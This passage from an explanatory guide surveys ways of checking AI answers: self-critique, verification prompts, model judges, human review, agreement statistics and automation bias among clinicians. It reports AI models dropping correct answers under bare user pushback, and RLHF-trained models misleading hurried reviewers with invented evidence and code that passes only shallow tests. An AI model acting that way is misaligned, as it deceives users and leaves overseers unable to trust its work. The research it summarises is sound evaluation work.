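| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.0 | 85.4 | 72.8 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 94.5 | 97.6 | 86.6 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 64.6 | 68.1 | 46.1 |

Without the answer key, accuracy fell on seven of the eight sets of questions. The researchers attributed the drop to the model finding fault with correct answers in its critiques. The first prompt probably encourages this, because it tells the model to find problems.

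RCI worked better for controlling a computer, where part of the check came from outside the model. Each mouse or keyboard instruction had to match a fixed format, so software could reject one that didn't and ask for another.

Newer prompts are meant to separate giving feedback from solving the task. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) uses prompts that tell the model to name the exact phrases to change, without solving the task itself. This makes the feedback easier for a person to check, but specific feedback can still be wrong.

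### Separate factual questions

A long answer can contain errors that the model would avoid if asked about each fact alone. **Chain-of-Verification**, introduced by Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, uses this difference:

1. Generate a draft answer.
2. Give the model the original question and the draft, and ask for questions that would test the draft's facts. The prompt includes examples that pair a fact with a question.
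3. Put each question to the model in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
4. Ask whether each reply agrees with the draft, then ask for a new answer that uses only the facts that agree.

ChatGPT's list of politicians born in New York City included Hillary Clinton. When ChatGPT was asked separately where she was born, its answer was Chicago, so she was left out of the final list.

When Llama 65B, an early open model, listed people by profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. The best version of the method raised the share of right names to 36%, mainly by deleting names. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

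When the model wrote biographies, an automatic fact-checker judged 55.9% of the facts in the drafts correct. The share rose to 60.8% when the model answered the test questions with the draft still in view, to 63.7% when it answered them in separate prompts, and to 71.4% with the explicit comparison in step 4. The final biographies were shorter, averaging 12.3 facts instead of 16.6. Correct facts fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, and wrong ones from 7.3 to 3.5. The study compared the method with a single draft, so it doesn't show whether another use of the extra compute would have done as well.

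Open questions such as "Where was she born?" work better than yes-or-no questions such as "Was she born in New York?" because the model tends to answer yes whatever fact the question contains. On a harder set of lists, open questions gave a precision of 22%, and yes-or-no questions 19%.

A test question also has to check the right fact. In an example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, a draft mentions the 1845 US annexation of Texas, but the test question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico. The model answers 1836, and the comparison is supposed to report an inconsistency. Both dates are correct because they refer to different events, so a revision based on this comparison could remove a true fact.

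A new prompt won't supply a fact the model doesn't know. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering. Looking up the answers to the test questions in a trusted source would avoid this.

### Working backwards from the answer

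*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check an answer by hiding part of the problem. Suppose Jackie has 10 apples and Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. The model samples two answers, 2 and 18. A prompt turns the question and each answer into a statement, such as "Jackie has 2 more apples than Adam". Software then replaces the 10 with X and asks the model for the value of X. With the answer 2, the model should get 10, which matches the original problem. With 18, it should get 26, which does not match.

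The software hides each number in turn and repeats the test several times. A candidate's score is the number of times the model recovers the hidden value, and the software picks the candidate with the highest score. Hiding only one number at random would be risky, because some numbers don't affect the answer. If Dana works on Friday, Saturday and Sunday and the question asks only about weekend pay, the model couldn't work out Dana's Friday hours from any answer. For questions without numbers, the software instead asks the model whether the conditions and the proposed answer are true together.

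With an early OpenAI model, the method raised GSM8K accuracy from 60.8% for a single answer to 65.1%. Majority voting alone reached 78.0%. Adding the backward check to voting raised this only to 78.3%, about four more questions out of 1,319, so voting already provided most of the check's benefit.

The backward check suits mathematics best. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) compared it with a plain prompt asking GPT-4o to verify a solution. The backward check's verdicts were right 82% of the time on competition mathematics, compared with 75% for the plain prompt, but it did no better on two sets of logic problems. The backward check can also miss a misreading of the question, because the same misreading may lead the model back to the hidden number.

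### A second model as judge

A different model can judge the answer instead. It may grade one answer or choose the better of two, and it may receive a reference answer or a list of criteria. This avoids asking a model to criticise its own work, but model judges have their own biases.

A judge may favour the answer it reads first or last. Running each comparison in both orders can detect this. If the judge chooses the same answer both times in 70 of 100 pairs and switches in the other 30, it is safest to count those 30 as ties. They would have looked like ordinary verdicts if each pair had been run in only one order.

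Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. A labelled sample can measure this bias if it includes pairs in which the shorter answer is right. A judge's preference for its own writing, or for similar text, is harder to isolate. A high false acceptance rate on its own wrong answers doesn't prove this preference, because those errors may be hard for any judge to detect. A better test is to have two judges grade the same set of answers, including some written by each, and see whether each is more lenient towards its own.

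The judge's ability also matters. In VerifiAgent, a judge first checks that a solution is complete and consistent, then tests it with tools such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. The system keeps sampling answers until one passes. If none passes within the limit, it takes a majority vote. The table shows the percentage of competition math problems answered correctly.

| Model that answered | One answer | Majority vote | GPT-4o as judge | o1-mini as judge |
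|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| o3-mini | 87.9 | 91.1 | 88.3 | 91.4 |

The much weaker GPT-4o was a poor judge of o3-mini's answers, and voting worked better. The systems with a judge generated about one or two answers per question, while voting used up to ten. These counts exclude the judge's own work, but Han and colleagues report that the total cost was still lower with a judge.

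### The dispute over self-correction

Early papers reported large gains from self-critique. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that these gains came from how researchers had set up their experiments. Huang and colleagues ran the critique-and-revise procedure both with and without an answer key to stop revision once the answer was right. The table shows the percentage of right answers after up to two rounds.

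| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key prevents the loop from changing a right answer to a wrong one. It also lets the model guess again whenever it is wrong. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so a program that replaced GPT-3.5's wrong answers with randomly chosen untried options would reach 87.9% after two rounds. That achieves nearly all of the gain to 89.7% without any critique.

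Without the answer key, part of the drop in accuracy came from the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round with a prompt to look for serious problems in the answer, but only to 91.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. The second prompt still lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round and 41.5% after two.

Revision can also appear to help because the first prompt was weak. In one test from a paper on a method called Self-Refine, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that the model had to use all of them, but the feedback prompt had it identify the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the test, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they changed the first prompt to ask for all the words, the share was 81.8% before revision and 75.1%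 after.

Generating several answers can improve accuracy even if having models criticize them doesn't. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy after producing nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a literature review by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found the same problems in other studies. The methods RCI and Reflexion used the correct answers to guide revision. Some of Self-Refine's initial prompts included examples that didn't match the task. Several studies of removing harmful content didn't initially ask the model for a harmless answer. A system called RARR searched the web when revising but not when drafting, so it may produce good final answers without showing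 that revision was necessary.

The survey found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct its own answers, except on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Chain-of-Verification fits this exception because a list of politicians can be split into claims that are checked separately. The survey also found that revision works well when the model gets reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code.

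Later work found more exceptions. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that its prompting method matched or beat majority voting. With small models, one version beat voting by more than 20 points on the Game of 24 and by more than 15 points on word sorting. Answers to both tasks have to satisfy explicit rules. That fits *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), which argues that the value of self-correction depends on the task, and the earlier finding that Gemini checked its plans much better when the rules were spelled out.

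Papers for and against self-correction disagree less than their titles suggest. Criticizing and revising an answer can improve it if the process brings in new information or makes checking easier. Otherwise, the critic usually misses the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this problem is worst in smaller models.

### Repairs that only change the format

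Even in a fair comparison, a formatting change can look like a correction. Suppose a model is given 100 questions and gets 60 right and 25 wrong. Its other 15 responses reach the output limit before giving a final answer, so the software marks them wrong. A review prompt then lets the model write more, and ten of those 15 responses now end with a right answer. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, although the model may not have corrected any mistakes in its reasoning.

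Chen, Qu and Wang separated corrections from formatting changes by recording whether software could read the final answer before and after revision. They counted a change as a possible correction only if both answers were readable. They tested seven models, from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. In the 12 combinations of model and task where a substantial share of answers were unreadable, formatting changed accuracy more than corrections did. For the two largest models, revision raised accuracy by up to 27.5 percentage points, but the net gain from changes between readable answers was zero in all five tests.

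The researchers tested this explanation by making the models state a final answer in a readable form, based on reasoning they had already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the effect of changes between readable answers. Formatting didn't explain the whole effect, because the smallest models did change their answers when reviewing them, often for the worse.

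The same models seemed to get worse with prompts that used up the output limit during the review, so formatting could also account for part of some negative results. Anyone testing a revision loop should count unreadable answers separately. It also helps to compare the review with a second prompt that asks only for the final answer and has the same output limit.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

Users often challenge an answer without offering evidence against it. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested how four models responded to this on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. After the first answer, the user wrote either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", whether or not the answer was right. The table shows how many answers were right, and how many changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong after each challenge.

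| Model | First answer | "Are you sure?" | Fixed / broken | "You are wrong!" | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 7 / 2 | 166 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 6 / 72 | 114 | 11 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 10 / 9 | 49 | 11 / 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 12 / 6 | 77 | 18 / 14 |

GPT-5.2 changed half of its right answers after a mild question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its right answers after the question but changed most of them when contradicted. Neither challenge included any information about the problem. Saadat and Nemzer attribute the changes to training that rewards agreement with users, who may prefer a model that backs down. The earlier FlipFlop experiment also found that challenges often lowered accuracy.

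Newer models may behave differently, and repeating the test on questions with known answers would show whether they do. Without that test, a changed answer after "Are you sure?" is poor evidence that the first one was wrong. Asking the question again in a new conversation gives a second answer without pressing the model to change its first.

### Training a model to check itself

Prompting a model to check its answer relies on the ability it already has, but training can improve that ability. Many of the earlier training methods that Kamoi and colleagues reviewed needed more than 100,000 examples of feedback, written by people or by stronger models. Newer methods use reinforcement learning. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two of them. SCoRe trains a model to correct itself over several turns, and S²R rewards both checking and correcting.

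Training a model to solve problems doesn't reliably teach it to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. For the second version, they sampled eight solutions to each problem, marked them against an answer key, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones, so that approving everything would earn no more than guessing.

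They then had each model judge solutions written by another model, and measured how well it solved six sets of mathematics problems itself.

| Model size | Judgements right, before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check | Problems solved, trained to solve | Problems solved, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
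| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models trained to check answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to check used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for the version trained to solve. But it did clearly worse on the hardest recent competition problems, from AIME 2025, solving 11.7% compared with 18.1%.

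Both versions had the same number of training steps and examples per step, but the models trained to check used somewhat more compute because they also had to generate the solutions they judged. For the largest model, training to check had little advantage over training to solve, so the benefit might be even smaller for the larger models people now use. Combining the two kinds of training worked better than training to solve alone.

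Phrases such as "let me check that" in a model's reasoning aren't evidence that it can find and fix its errors. The study cites analyses which found that most such checks have little effect on the final answer.

### Coding agents that audit their own patches

A coding agent might check its own work well because it can both reread it and run software. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using extra effort on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, with Qwen3-Coder-30B as the model throughout. A step is one action by the agent, such as running a command.

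| Method | Problems solved | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.8% | 41,332 |
| Repeated self-audit | 36.8% | 189,371 |
| Independent retries | 44.2% | 130,564 |
| Eight attempts | 46.8% | 275,943 |
| Search guided by a before-and-after test | 52.8% | 132,697 |

A coding agent that audited its own patch took more than four times as many steps as it did in a single attempt and solved no more problems. Between 78% and 85% of the audits left the code unchanged. Starting again with an independent attempt solved more problems than auditing and took fewer steps. When an agent writes a test for its own patch, the test can contain the same misunderstanding of the bug report, so the wrong patch passes.

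The most successful method ran each test on the code with and without the patch and gave no credit to a test that passed both times. The search also tried different places in the code and different kinds of repair, so the gain didn't come from testing alone.

The researchers then trained the agent to write better tests. Software introduced faults into the agent's patches, and the agent earned a reward when its tests caught the faulty versions and a penalty when it accepted a wrong patch. The agent first learned to imitate good examples, then trained with reinforcement learning. On 270 problems left out of training, the share it solved on the first attempt rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, and the share it solved when choosing one of eight patches rose from 33.5% to 50.5%.

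The trained agent's tests are still a weak basis for accepting a patch. On a fixed set of correct and incorrect patches, their precision rose from 26.8% to 41.7%, so more than half of the patches they accepted were wrong. Precision would be higher in a set with more correct patches, but the agent's approval would still need confirmation from tests it didn't write.

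## Having people check answers

People can judge answers that software can't run or test against formal rules, and they supply many of the labels used to measure how well other checks work. How much to trust their judgment depends on the question. Even an experienced reviewer can be wrong about the year a bridge opened, but users are the authority on their own preferences, such as where to keep the cereal. Factual review therefore needs qualified reviewers and a way to catch their mistakes. When asking about preferences, the aim is to learn a lot from a few questions.

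### Learning a preference from a few examples

The most direct method is to have the user confirm every choice, as a simulated robot called STARS does in the section on combining checks. This gets tedious when there are many objects to put away. Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, built a household robot that needs only a few examples:

1. The user says where some objects go. For example, the drawer is for white socks and yellow shirts, and the closet is for black or dark purple shirts.
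2. A language model summarises the examples as a rule, such as "light-coloured clothes in the drawer, dark-coloured clothes in the closet".
3. The model extracts the categories from the rule, and an image classifier assigns each object on the floor to one of them.
4. The robot puts the object in the place that the rule gives for its category.

The researchers tested the rules on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places to put things and two example objects per place. Using a version of GPT-3, the method chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects. The model was right 78.5% of the time when it went straight from the examples to the new objects without writing a rule. In the clothes example, working without a rule, it wrongly put navy socks in the drawer and a beige shirt in the closet, as many people would, because it missed that this user sorts by colour. With no examples from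 the user, the model was right only 45.6% of the time.

Rules written by people raised the figure to 97.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from poor summaries. Some poor summaries are easy to catch by having the model apply its rules to the objects the user has already placed. The model put only 91.8% of these objects where the user had said. A rule that misplaces one of the user's examples should go back to the user, who can read it in a few seconds and correct it.

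In a separate study, 40 people compared TidyBot's placements with those of a simpler method, which put each new object with the most similar example. They preferred TidyBot's placements 46.9% of the time and the simpler method's 19.1%, and otherwise called the two equally good. They were judging how well the placements matched somebody else's wishes, so they could be wrong. They favoured the method with more correct placements 82.2% of the time, or 95.4% if "equally good" never counts as a mistake.

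The real robot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. It failed to locate 7.5% of them, and most of its other failures came from misidentifying an object or fumbling it. The language model always chose the right place when given a category. Confirming the rule with the user would not have prevented these failures, and catching them requires checking what the robot did.

### A procedure for factual review

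Reviewing facts takes more preparation, because nobody's word is final:

1. **Choose reviewers** who could answer the question themselves or know where to look it up. Test them on a few answers whose status is already known.
2. **Write the instructions.** Define "correct", give examples of borderline cases and say which sources count. Include "can't tell" as a verdict, so that reviewers don't have to guess.
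3. **Hide the model's confidence**, its name and the results of other checks. For short questions, have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the model's.
4. **Collect independent verdicts** from at least two people, who shouldn't see each other's verdicts or discuss the answer first.
5. **Settle disagreements** by having the reviewers compare evidence, then ask another expert if they still disagree. Keep the original verdicts. If the instructions caused the disagreement, rewrite them and review the affected answers again.
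6. **Re-check a random sample**, including answers on which everybody agreed. Adding some answers with known errors shows how many wrong answers the reviewers accept.

A study of AI-assisted diagnosis directly supports having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the model's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the August 2026 study, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI tool. People deferred to the tool more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Even physicians did this, and the effect was especially strong when the tool also explained its suggestion.

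A second reviewer finds errors that the first one misses. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two people mark the mistakes in failed attempts by an AI research agent. On average, 63.0% of the mistakes one person marked were also marked by the other, and their combined list had 555 mistakes. If the two people marked about the same number, each found roughly 405 of the 555.

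We can also use the overlap to estimate how many mistakes both people missed. If they searched independently and every mistake was equally easy to find, each found about 63% of all the mistakes, and both missed 37% × 37%, or about 14%. The total would be around 640 instead of 555. The real total is probably higher, because a mistake that is hard for one person to notice tends to be hard for the other.

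### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who pass most answers will often agree by chance. **Cohen's kappa** measures how much they agree beyond that. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 answers:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A fails | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 15 = 85 answers, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. If A passed 80% of answers at random and B passed 75% at random, they would both pass 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% and both fail 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 0.65, and

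κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that. Here kappa was 0.57, meaning the reviewers achieved 57% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. Suppose two reviewers each fail five answers out of 100, but never the same ones. They agree on 90% of the answers, yet kappa is −0.05, because two people who each pass 95% at random would agree slightly more often. The low kappa is appropriate if the review is meant to find wrong answers, since the reviewers never rejected the same answer. Reporting the full table of both reviewers' verdicts along with kappa helps, because very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same kappa.

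Neither number shows that the verdicts are correct. When two reviewers disagree about an answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so the 15 disagreements in the table mean that at least 15 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, an average error rate of at least 7.5%. The table sets no upper limit on the error rate, because both reviewers may have relied on the same outdated textbook or trusted the same confident wording, and passed dozens of the same wrong answers.

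A model's repeated answers can also agree with each other without being accurate. *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies* compared ChatGPT-4o with neurologists on real cases of nerve disease. The model's repeated outputs agreed with a kappa of 0.78, but its leading diagnosis was right only 65.5% of the time.

Low agreement is more informative. If kappa is low for one kind of question, it's probably because the instructions for that kind are unclear or the reviewers don't know enough to judge it.

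### Choosing what people review

Few organisations can afford to have people review every answer, so something has to decide which ones they see. One option is to pick questions on which the model's sampled answers disagree. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, did this to get more from a small amount of human work. In their method, **Active-Prompt**, people don't review answers. They write worked examples for the prompt, and the model's disagreement determines which questions they write them for:

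1. Take up to 1,000 questions and sample ten answers to each.
2. Calculate the disagreement, u = h/k, where h is the number of different answers and k is the number of samples.
3. Select the few questions with the highest disagreement (usually eight or fewer).
4. Have a person write out the reasoning and the correct answer for each.
5. Put these examples in the prompt for all later questions.

One early OpenAI model averaged 74.9% accuracy on eight sets of reasoning questions when its examples were chosen by disagreement, and 71.8% when they were chosen at random. The gain was smaller with a stronger model, from 79.4% to 80.9%. The same person wrote the examples for both methods, so the choice of questions probably explains the gains. Choosing questions by the model's stated confidence worked badly, because the model was overconfident.

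The disagreement score is crude because it only counts how many different answers appear. Ten answers that split nine to one get the same score as ten that split five to five, but their entropy is 0.33 and 0.69 respectively. When Diao and colleagues selected by entropy, average accuracy was slightly higher than with disagreement for both models.

Reviewers can use the same ranking to choose which answers to check, but it puts errors that the model repeats consistently last. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, u is 1/10, the lowest possible score. Suppose that the samples disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions, and that 40% of the answers to those are wrong, compared with 10% for the other 800. Each group then contains 80 wrong answers. Reviewing the 200 disputed answers would find 80 errors, while reviewing 200 at random would find about 32. But nobody would review the answers containing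 the other 80 errors. Spending part of the review time on a random sample of the other 800 answers would give an estimate of how many of them are wrong.

An automated filter also decided what people saw in OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that the company had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, the filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for 731 tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

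| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents investigated, then a researcher decided | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers judged each task | 249 | 34.1% |

The engineers were trained on the benchmark's goals, the types of fault and the difficult cases. They read the task, the tests and the official solution and formed a judgement before looking at the automated analysis. Disagreements and uncertain cases went to further review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one faulty task, whose description asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two.

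The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that covered too little and so could let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. Reviewing a random 60 of them would have helped. If none of the 60 had been broken, the share of broken tasks among the 445 would probably be below 5%. Mixing those 60 in with the flagged tasks would also have kept the engineers from assuming that everything they saw was suspect. At five engineers per task, this would have added 300 reviews to the 1,430 needed for the flagged tasks.

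### Persuasive wrong answers

Reviewers tend to take shortcuts when time is limited, and training can teach a model to produce answers that pass these quicker checks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two small, older models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of.

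One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices. Reviewers had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. Their error rate across all answers, right and wrong, rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The model had barely improved at the task. Reviewers reported that it defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

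The other model wrote programs, and reviewers had ten minutes to judge each one. The training raised the false acceptance rate by 18.3 percentage points. In a pilot study, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed more thorough ones. Its programs also became harder to read.

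The reviewers had a financial incentive to be accurate. A correct verdict on a program given with full confidence earned $9, while a confident mistake earned $1. But the passages had about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, so reviewers could not have checked them properly in three minutes. The error rates would probably be lower with more time. The experiment is still a reason not to judge a model by hurried reviewers' approval, especially if the model was trained on that approval.

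### What clinicians miss

Medicine has some of the best experiments on expert review, because researchers can plant errors in AI advice and count how many doctors follow it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

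The physicians whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had none. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. They had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, so the training did not fully protect them from the errors.

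Experience helps people check answers, but sometimes only a little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
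|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so these figures measure trust in supposed AI advice and don't describe any real product. They still show why reviewers may be most vulnerable to a wrong answer after a long run of correct ones, when a system seems to need the least checking.

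In the dermatology study, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI tool gave a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation, according to Columbia DBMI. For laypeople, explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a similar imbalance among 111 medical students. Compared with no explanation, misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, but correct ones did not significantly improve them.

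The results for doctors vary too much to give a general error rate for expert review. The studies used different tasks, and the radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. An organisation that relies on expert review can measure its own error rate by planting errors in the material its reviewers check.

Reviewers can also fail to benefit from a right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. Physicians with access must often have failed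 to get its best answers or decided not to use them. Access also saved little time, as physicians averaged 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it.

### When there is too much to review

Models can produce work faster than people can read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled.

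The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half received approval without comment throughout. Starting from 100 pull requests, the changes work out roughly as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
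| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Automated review made up for much of this shortfall, covering 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that has become harder to maintain. The company was also unusually well prepared, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories.

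A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully or not at all. Planting a few known faults among the changes would show which is more common. It also makes sense to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, so that people don't skip reviews just because they are short of time.

### Tools that help reviewers

Software can reduce the work of review by pointing people to likely errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test on 200 radiology reports with planted mistakes, such as omissions and left-right confusions.

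| Reader | Errors caught | Time per report | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.7% | 3.5 seconds | $0.03 |
| Senior radiologists | 89.3% | At least 25.1 seconds | – |
| Attending radiologists and residents | 80.0% | At least 25.1 seconds | – |

The fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds and cost $0.42 per report. GPT-4 was seven times as fast and cost one-fourteenth as much, which makes it attractive for a first pass. But it missed about one error in six, so reports it doesn't flag still need some human review.

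False alarms can use up the time saved. The same review describes a commercial tool for detecting reports that confused left and right. Of the 898 reports it flagged, 64% were false alarms, so people would have had to read about 575 correct reports to find roughly 320 with errors. A newer system based on generative AI classified 97.4% of these reports correctly, and 98.3% when it was also given the images. Using it to screen the flagged reports before people read them would remove most of the unnecessary work.

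A warning can also make reviewers more critical of a model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each piece of advice, they saw a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged across three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

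Showing these ratings doesn't conflict with hiding the model's own confidence, because the ratings came from other models and so added some outside evidence. The trial tested both parts of the warning together, so it doesn't show which one helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than a mistake that many models make on their own. If all three models shared the mistake, the green light would make the wrong answer more convincing. It would be safer to show the rating only after reviewers have recorded their own verdict, then let them revise that verdict.

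A model can help people check a long document by listing the problems it finds. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so the AI reviewers often found real problems that the human reviewers had missed. People still have to check such points, because about 18% were not correct.

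Adding more AI reviewers helps less than adding the first. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. An AI reviewer is therefore more useful alongside a human panel than in place of one.

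## Combining checks and deciding their order

Human review usually costs far more than an automatic check, so it makes sense to save it for answers that automatic checks can't settle. Anyone who combines checks has to decide which comes first and what happens to an answer that fails. How much a second check adds depends mainly on whether it makes different mistakes from the first.

### STARS, a complete system

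Kirk and colleagues combined several checks in STARS, the system that controls their simulated robot. The robot has to tidy a kitchen, put away groceries and clear an office desk. For each object, it asks a language model for a goal, such as "the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed", and then plans its own movements. STARS chooses the goal in five steps:

1. Collect several candidate goals with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable.
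2. Simulate what would happen if the robot used each goal. The robot's software looks for words it doesn't know, objects it can't see and actions it can't perform.
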